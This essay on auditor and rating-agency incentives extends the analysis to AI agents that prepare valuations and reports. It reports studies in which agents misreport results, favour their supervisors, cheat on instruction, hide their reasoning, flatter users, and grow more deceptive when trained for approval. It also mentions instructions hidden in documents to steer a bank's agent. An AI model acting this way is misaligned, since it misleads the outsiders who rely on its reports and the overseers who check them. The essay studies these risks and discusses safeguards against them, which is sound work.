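The PCAOB inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments have refused to let it inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looked at foreign companies listed in the United States and compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce their own laws, but the results suggest that inspection can make auditors stricter even when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

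Inspection is expensive. The PCAOB spends several hundred million dollars a year, most of it from a charge on listed companies. Inspection also works less well if auditors know which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the Big Four, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and recent PCAOB employees. They used the lists to review and improve the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

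Leaks would have been less useful in Gujarat, where an engineer could take another sample from the same chimney and compare the results. PCAOB inspectors mostly examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and a well-documented audit can still reach the wrong conclusion. Credit ratings are even harder to check, because a second analyst can only offer another opinion. The NAIC allows for this by setting a three-notch threshold for challenging a rating.

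## Shopping and catering when the hired party is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as reading files, running calculations and writing reports. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A property company might use an agent to value a building and send the valuation to a bank, or a business owner might have one write the due-diligence report for possible buyers. The bank and the buyers are outsiders, in much the same position as bond investors who rely on a credit rating.

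Experiments have tested parts of this arrangement, but none of those described here observed real clients choosing between competing developers. They are therefore better evidence of what agents can be made to do than of how a market would shape them.

### Agents that certify and agents that advocate

An AI agent closely resembles a rating agency when it presents its report as a fair assessment, but less so when it openly advocates, as in a sales pitch or a negotiation. People reading an advertisement expect the seller to have picked the flattering facts, and they allow for that. The Supreme Court drew a similar line between lawyers and auditors in *Arthur Young*.

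An advocate owes outsiders less than a certifier does, but it still must not tell them anything false. An agent selling a watch case may praise its colours without mentioning that it scratches easily, but it must not call the case silicone if it is made of something else. A certifier must also disclose the scratching, because leaving it out would make the assessment unfair.

Many documents contain both advocacy and factual claims. A house brochure may include an agent's estimate of the heating bill, and buyers who discount the brochure's praise may still treat the estimate as a measurement. Legal work starts with advice and ends in advocacy, and partiality in the advice can undermine the advocacy. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models in legal consultations, found that the models could adopt the client's version of disputed facts or invent support for it. The other side in a dispute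 expects a letter to be one-sided, but not to contain invented support.

It also matters whose name is on the report. Moody's puts its own name on a rating. A company may instead present its AI agent's valuation to a bank as the company's own figure, and the bank should then trust it no more than anything else the company says. The parallel with rating agencies and auditors is closest when the company presents the agent as independent, or when a professional firm signs a report that an agent largely wrote.

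### Rerunning an agent as a form of shopping

A company that wants another opinion from a rating agency has to pay a fee, share its data and wait. A company using an AI agent can run the same task again, reword the request or switch to another developer's model. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports experiments in which an agent completed a data analysis in about 15 minutes for about $1.68, so twenty analyses would cost about $34.

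The earlier calculation for honest rating agencies applies here too. The table shows how far, on average, the most favourable of several honest runs overshoots the true value, measured in standard deviations of a single run's error.

| Runs | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Suppose a building is worth $10 million and an agent's valuations of it average that amount, with a standard deviation of $500,000. Even if the agent made 20 valuations honestly, the highest would on average be about $930,000 too high if their errors were independent, and about $470,000 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.75.

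Runs of the same model probably share more of their errors than runs of different models, so a shopper gains more by changing provider than by rerunning the same model. If the errors of different developers' models were independent, one run from each of four developers would add 1.03 standard deviations. Twenty runs of one model would add less if their errors had a correlation of 0.75.

### How much the answers vary

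Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data on a large American share fund and the same six questions about how the market had changed. On the growth of trading volume, the middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from whether an agent had measured volume in dollars or in shares. A client who noticed this could ask for the measure that gave the answer it preferred, rather than run agents repeatedly and hope to get that answer by luck.

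Much of the variation was between models rather than between runs of the same model. Both models came from one developer, Anthropic, so the study does not show how much more a client could gain by going to a competitor. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than human researchers had used on a similar task, which limits what a client can get by rerunning them.

Such variation can change a conclusion as well as a number. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. On the same dataset, the agents' conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis often differed from run to run.

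### Asking for a particular answer

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agent's instructions. Some described the hypothesis as implausible, while others encouraged the agent to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without asking for any result, made only a modest difference.

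A second AI system checked the full record of every run. It rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to find support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. This check is useful, but a client can discard a rejected run and start another for very little money, and outsiders would seldom see the full record.

Reviewers who see only a summary of the method have a harder job. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state or strengthens it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real connection. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports. Human experts rated a sample of 40, and a majority of them passed 31.

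Each of these agents tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round of ten. The gap between their results grew as each agent decided what to try next, and again when it chose which result to report. So an agent can do a good deal of shopping in a single run, before the client reruns anything.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined the same immigration question but found a different result when agents were told the researcher's beliefs. The study ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Telling them that the researcher held an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Telling Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of supportive conclusions from 10 to 90 percent, although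 its estimates hardly changed. The agent did this by leaving out the rule that was meant to connect the estimates to a conclusion.

The two studies used different models, and only Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one result out of 100. These differences may explain why a belief alone was enough in their experiment. An outsider who reads a report could catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from its figures, but could not easily tell that the agent had selected those figures from many sound alternatives.

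A client may also get a favourable answer without appearing to ask for one. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that AI agents doing financial tasks gave up correct answers only a little more often when the user contradicted them. Their performance fell much further when they had personal information about the user that pointed to a different answer.

### An auditor's agent under pressure

The experiment closest to an actual audit is more reassuring. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested nine current models as assistants to an auditor of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons for the gap, each accounting for $550,000, but the documents supported only one, so the evidence supported an estimate of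 $1.4 million. After the agent gave its estimate, someone objected without offering new evidence.

When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the agents lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. None of the six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic lowered it. In other trials the finance chief hinted at a job for the human auditor. The agents then referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the finance chief added an irrelevant remark instead.

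However, the agent in this experiment worked for the auditor, so the finance chief was not its principal. The partner in charge of the audit was much closer to being one. Two of the three models that anyone can download and run usually gave way when the partner wanted a lower figure. Gemma 4 31B reduced its estimate in all 38 trials, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48. The six commercial models reduced theirs in only 10 of the 538 trials in which the partner or a colleague asked. A company that runs an agent itself takes the partner's place, and it can apply more pressure than Wang did with a single mild message.

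Even if a model resists pressure, a client may be able to get the answer it wants by running the model repeatedly. Of the 432 first estimates, made before anyone had objected, 36 matched management's figure. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave that figure in 8 of 48 runs. If the chance were the same for every account, a client that ran this model 20 times would have a 97 percent chance of getting management's figure at least once. If the errors came mostly from one or two accounts, rerunning would work for those and fail for the rest. The strongest models seldom or never made this mistake, so a client seeking management's figure would do better with a weaker one.

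In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) studied what agents do when nobody asks them for a favour. They told eight older models to give objective advice on whether a company should cut its spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. When the company was about to miss that target, the recommended cuts rose by an average of 8 percent of the budget among agents that reported to the chief executive, and by about 4 percent among agents that reported to an outside auditor.

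The difference between those two figures is only weakly significant. A follow-up gives better evidence that the agents were favouring their supervisor. The shift was 12 percent of the budget when the bonus was the supervisor's and 4 percent when it was another executive's. Five of the eight models showed a clear effect and the other three showed none. Shareholders would be the outsiders here, since they would lose the future income from the research.

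### How a developer could cater

Unlike a rating agency, an AI agent doesn't lose a fee when it refuses a client, because the money goes to its developer. The developer would cater to clients through training and product choices, such as which settings it offers and which requests the model refuses. In the honesty condition, g would be the extra revenue from clients who prefer a lenient model, and V would be the future profits that depend on other people trusting the model.

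There is some evidence that users reward leniency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated a flattering model's responses about 9 percent higher in quality than a franker model's. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

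Developers commonly train models on users' ratings, so a product could become lenient without anyone deciding that it should. Participants who had received the flattery were less willing to apologise or make amends, so it also affected people outside the conversation.

Companies that commission valuations may behave differently from people who want comfort after a quarrel. A company may want a generous valuation to show its bank but an accurate one for deciding whether to sell. A developer whose model always gave generous valuations would lose the work that requires accuracy. It would lose less of that work if clients could choose how lenient the model should be.

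### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested directly whether training models for commercial success makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model played an audience of 20 people, who compared two versions of each message and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

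The table shows the results of that variant. A third model, GPT-4o, judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
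| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description. The largest relative increase, 189 percent, took false posts from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The absolute changes in misleading sales pitches are smaller still, with about four more in 1,024 for Qwen. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods.

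When El and Zou described the audience members by age, education and income instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false election claims did not increase on average.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that success with a simulated audience can carry over to human buyers. They may have been persuaded by something other than the false claims.

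These models were advocates, and the audience chose the winner directly, as shoppers do. El and Zou did not test what happens when a client chooses and outsiders rely on the result. They also did not vary the number of competitors, so the experiment measures the effect of training for approval, not of adding a rival. The simulated customers could not check a claim, return a product or warn others. Because deception could not be exposed, the honesty condition would predict it wherever it brought any gain. A real market might punish some deception, but this experiment does not show how much.

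### People who ask machines to cheat

The honesty of a report depends as much on the principal's behaviour as on the agent's. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on both. In the simplest experiment, people rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by inflating the numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

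| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| People told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| People chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| People set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out what they wanted. A developer that offers clients a dial marked "maximize profit" could therefore end up with more false reports than one that makes them write explicit rules, even if both use the same model.

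Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for four language models. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied in about 95 percent of cases in the die game and 60 percent in a similar game about declaring taxable income. General reminders about fairness reduced compliance somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's own instructions reduced it most, but a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

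In a further experiment, people saw how agents had reported past rolls and then chose one. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. This is the closest parallel among the findings on AI agents to the pressure that audit clients put on auditors, because a developer with such customers would gain by offering a dishonest model.

The stakes were a few cents, though, and no developer was competing for the business. There was also no bank or investor who could read the reports and stop trusting them. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often. Wang's experiment cannot show whether they do, because nobody in it told the agent outright to falsify a figure.

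### What differs from rating agencies and auditors

An agent can leave a record of everything it tried, whereas issuers and rating agencies can discuss a preliminary rating without leaving much trace. If outsiders knew that a valuation was the best of 20, they could correct for it. The record can also include reasoning that the report omits. In one of So and Imas's trials, the model wrote in its reasoning that cutting research would secure the chief executive's bonus and that the bonus should not drive the decision. Its final recommendation was to cut the research, with no mention of the bonus.

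But the record belongs to the client or the developer, and outsiders normally see only the report. A client that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can delete the records of the other 19 attempts.

A pattern of leniency is easier to measure in an AI model than in an audit firm, because a single model may serve millions of clients, while a firm's leniency may be confined to one partner or one large account. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for flattery in conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it found flattery in 9 percent of these conversations overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. No regulator could survey audit partners' conversations with finance directors in this way.

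A fault in one widely used model affects every client at once. If the model overvalues office buildings, many banks will hold too little collateral, much as the rating agencies' shared mistake about house prices affected thousands of bonds. A developer can also give large customers their own version or settings, which would bring back the favouritism that arrangers of structured securities seem to have enjoyed.

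Outsiders can use AI too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 published papers and concluded that they were becoming reliable at repeating an analysis from the original data and code. Gao and Xiao had agents try reasonable alternatives to the methods in ten published studies, for tens of dollars per study. In five of the ten, the researchers had assured readers that a result was robust, but the study's own data did not support that claim.

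Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this kind of check, the m-value, which shows how extreme a reported result is among the results that other sound analyses of the same data would give. An m-value below 0.05 means the result is among the most extreme 5 percent. For about $100, agents produced enough analyses of the immigration data to judge every human study of it, and 13.5 percent of the human results fell in that range.

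Such a test would catch only some shopping. If a client reported the best of 20 independent runs, the m-value would fall below 0.05 about 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single honest run. The outsider also needs the data, and a borrower that keeps its leases and repair bills private can prevent a second valuation, just as arrangers could prevent unsolicited ratings. If the bank uses the same model as the borrower, it may repeat the borrower's error.

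Where outsiders have the data, they can expose a false report within hours, while an inflated AAA rating might go unnoticed for years. That raises p in the honesty condition. The effect is largest for claims that someone can recalculate or inspect, such as a sum in a set of accounts or the material of a watch case, and much smaller for forecasts, such as whether a borrower will repay.

Quick exposure may not hurt the developer much either. Clients who wanted a lenient model have no reason to leave when its leniency is exposed, unless banks and buyers begin to refuse its reports. The developer can also replace the model and say the new version fixes the fault, and outsiders then have to start testing again.

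## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

The safeguards that worked best on auditors took control away from the client. AI developers have mostly relied instead on published rules for how their models should treat people other than the client. These rules mainly address catering and can do little about shopping, because an agent that gives an honest valuation has no information about the nineteen valuations its client has already requested.

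### What developers promise outsiders

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the developer Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and is also used to train the model. It lists three kinds of principal, which are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Everyone else is a third party. Claude should give weight to third parties' interests but need not follow their instructions.

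Claude should not deceive or harm third parties on a principal's behalf, and it should almost never lie to anyone it deals with or mislead them with true statements. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. Persuasive writing that a user requests does not count as lying, so the rules for advocacy differ from those for certification.

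According to Lawfare, the values in Claude's constitution take precedence over any other instructions from Anthropic or a user, so a client should not be able to override them. But honesty is not one of the constitution's few absolute rules, although Askell and colleagues treat it as close to one. This safeguard therefore depends on Claude's judgement and on how well the training worked.

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, an order that its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. OpenAI sets the limits, businesses that build applications give instructions within them, and users direct the model within what both allow. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organises the rules around five values. One of them is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people the model's work affects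 and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A client can switch off some of these rules. Users can explicitly override rules at the user level, but clients cannot change those at the top, or "root", level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one and reports that the rule on controlling and communicating an agent's side effects moved from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted this, though according to an AI model consulted for the comparison, it made no practical difference.

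The honesty rule in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred misleading the user, and the user could waive it. A bank that reads a borrower's report is not the user, and it gets more protection from the root-level rules, which now emphasize preventing illegal acts more. Lying to a bank to get a loan is a crime in the United States, so an agent that follows the rules should refuse to invent a tenant for the report. It could probably still pick the most flattering of several defensible valuation methods.

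### Can the promises survive competition?

A developer with strict rules may lose clients to one with looser rules, just as Moody's lost most of its CMBS business after tightening its standards. S&P's return to the fusion market suggests that a firm may then loosen its standards to win clients back. Clients can change AI models more easily than they can change rating agencies, and they can run a downloaded model without a provider monitoring its use. Developers can also rewrite their rules, as OpenAI did in October.

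A law that applied to every provider would reduce the advantage of being lax. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should be built to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They also suggested that the law could give agents duties without rights. A human broker who lies for a client can be personally liable to the victim, but software has no money to pay damages, so it matters more that the agent refuses to lie. Such a law would still depend on agents recognising what is illegal, and some users would remove the refusals from downloaded models.

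Not every client wants a lenient agent. Strong insurers sought ratings from S&P because it was stricter than A.M. Best. Similarly, a borrower with sound finances might pay for an agent that banks trust if this led to a cheaper loan. But the bank would have to know which agents were strict, and that the borrower had not run the agent many times and submitted only the most favorable result.

The harm from competition may also be small. Fitch's growth raised corporate ratings by a fraction of a notch, and an extra garage turned about one failed emissions test in 80 into a pass. If AI agents are similar, most of their false reports would have other causes. But the rating agencies and garages in those studies already faced regulators and laws against fraud, so the results do not show that competition would do little harm without such oversight.

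Legal rules can also make judgements less useful. After the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue, their ratings became lower but not more accurate. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its model to value every building cautiously and fill each report with warnings. This is most likely if courts punish developers for forecasts that turn out wrong. Rules about facts and procedure, such as a ban on inventing leases or deleting records, are much less likely to have this effect, so the law should start with them.

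### A loan file written by an agent

Suppose a property company wants to borrow against the $10 million office building from the earlier example. Its agent prepares a loan file with the leases, the running costs and a valuation, and the bank will lend 65 percent of the building's value. As before, each honest valuation has a standard deviation of $500,000, and the correlation between runs is 0.75.

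If the company submits the highest of 20 valuations, that valuation will be about $470,000 too high on average. The bank will lend about $300,000 too much, even though the agent was honest every time.

### Recording runs and disclosing discarded results

An AI system can record every run at almost no cost. If the bank knew the number of runs, it could correct for the inflation. Seeing all 20 valuations would be better, because the bank could then use their average without knowing how closely the errors were correlated. The average would be only slightly more accurate than a single run, with a standard deviation of about $437,000, because runs of the same model share most of their errors.

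Another AI system can compare 20 full valuations in minutes, which would once have taken the bank's staff days. The company may have had good reasons to discard some of them, such as a wrong floor area, so it should be able to explain why.

Making sure that the record is complete is much harder. The company could delete its own records, so the provider would have to keep a record too and tell the bank how many runs there had been. But the provider would not know about runs on a competitor's model or on a model the company had downloaded.

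The company could also practise on a downloaded model before making the recorded run. It might try 20 approaches and discover that comparing the building with sales on two particular streets raises the valuation by $400,000. It would then need only one recorded run, with an instruction to use those streets.

The bank therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the number of runs. It also needs a record of what the agent tried in each run, because an agent can shop within a single run. Regulators would have to define a run, much as they would have had to define a preliminary rating. A request to value a nearly identical building probably should count as a run, but a general question about local rents probably should not.

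### Letting the bank choose the agent

The company gains nothing from shopping for a favorable valuation if the bank ignores that valuation and gets its own. For many property loans, American rules require the bank or its representative to hire the appraiser rather than accept one the borrower has hired.

AI makes this safeguard much cheaper. The bank can run its own agent on the company's documents for a few dollars, and can use models from several developers. If four models made independent errors, the average of their valuations would have a standard deviation of $250,000, far lower than for the average of 20 runs of one model. Models from different developers probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

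The company would still control most of the information. It could leave out a large repair bill, or hide instructions in a document that tell the bank's agent to ignore a problem. The bank should therefore get what information it can from other sources, such as property registers and tax records.

The bank must also want an accurate answer. Before the financial crisis, many American lenders sold their mortgages on, so they had less reason to worry about inflated valuations. In 2007, New York's attorney general sued an appraisal company, alleging that it had inflated home values under pressure from the lender Washington Mutual. If the bank plans to sell the loan, the buyer or someone acting for it should choose the agent.

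### Re-checking a random sample

The engineers in Gujarat re-measured only a sample of readings. But an AI agent can recalculate every sum in a loan file and compare every rent with the lease, so the bank doesn't need to check only a sample of that part of the work.

The bank still has to sample facts that someone must check outside the file, such as whether a tenant exists and pays the stated rent. For example, it might contact eight tenants at random in a building with 40 leases.

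| Invented leases among the 40 | Chance that the bank contacts at least one invented tenant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 61% |

A random sample is good at catching widespread fabrication but may miss a single large lie, so the bank should also check the most valuable leases every time. It should choose the sample only after it receives the file, so that whoever prepares the file can't know which leases will be checked. KPMG used leaked inspection lists to learn in advance which of its audits would be inspected.

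AI has also made these checks harder. An agent can produce a convincing lease, bank statements that match it, and emails from a tenant who does not exist. The bank should therefore find the tenants' contact details itself and sometimes send someone to the building.

Forecasts are no easier to check than before. If the bank's agent expects rents to fall and the company's agent expects them to rise, the disagreement doesn't prove that either was dishonest. The bank could investigate only large differences, as the NAIC does, but it would then miss smaller exaggerations.

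### Making the company liable

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. On the same principle, the property company would be responsible for whatever its agent told the bank.

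A false statement would be easier to trace through records of the agent's work than through a conversation between a manager and an accountant. But it may be harder to show that anyone intended to deceive the bank. Lying to a bank to get a loan is a federal crime only if the person knows the statement is false. A manager who told an agent to "make the strongest case" and never read the file might not know it contained a false statement. Vague goals also made cheating more common in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

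A rule that made the company pay for false facts in the file, whether or not anyone knew about them, would remove this excuse. But the company may have no money left by the time the bank discovers them. Property owners often put each building in a separate company, so the bank may be able to recover little beyond the building itself.

The bank might then want to sue the agent's developer, which has more money. This would be reasonable if the model had invented a tenant, or if the developer had offered a setting that put profit before accuracy. It would be less reasonable if the company had given the agent a forged lease, because the developer could not have known about the forgery.

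### AI companies will hire their own auditors

AI companies are about to become audit clients themselves. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

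- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

In early December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

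Each company will therefore choose and pay the auditor that judges it. The outsiders are customers, governments and anyone a dangerous model might harm. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), a newsletter article on the outside evaluators working with OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the same concern about auditors who depend on the companies they grade.

This arrangement has fewer protections than an ordinary company audit. The board committee resembles an audit committee, but no regulator inspects the auditors' work as the PCAOB inspects company audits, because the accord created no new legal requirements. There are only six large clients, so an auditor that loses one may lose a large part of its business. A few large arrangers had similar power over the rating agencies before 2008.

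### Standards, access and assignment

The accord also leaves the meaning of independence open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company could also get a favourable report without looking for a lenient auditor, by agreeing a narrow scope with the one it has. Readers might then mistake a clean report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

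Desai recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could benefit from rules that favour established auditors. The proposals would make poor audits easier to spot, but companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written its own standard for independent evaluations and called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers this request hard to reconcile with the members' own ties to the industry and its funders. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job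 offers.

The same article argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to test its next model, and may soften a report to get it. Having someone else pay would not solve this problem, because control over access gives the company much of the influence over these evaluators that paying the fee gives a client over an audit firm.

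In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more lasting arrangement, in which a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

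Government testers face a similar difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, works through voluntary agreements with developers. The article calls for a separate research body outside the industry that would also study risks beyond national security, such as threats to privacy.

The Gujarat trial suggests a stronger arrangement. The six companies could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and an outside body could randomly assign each one an auditor from a list of qualified firms. A second firm could then repeat a fifth of the tests, chosen at random. Repeating a test on the same version of a model is more like resampling a chimney's emissions than getting a second opinion on a bond, so it could expose careless or dishonest work.

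There may not be enough qualified firms for this to work well. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Random assignment would not help if most firms on the list shared the same bias. Another problem is that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The second firm would also need access to the exact version the first tested, even if the company had since replaced it.

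The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Assigning auditors would probably require a law, because a company that disliked its assigned auditor could otherwise leave the scheme and hire another.
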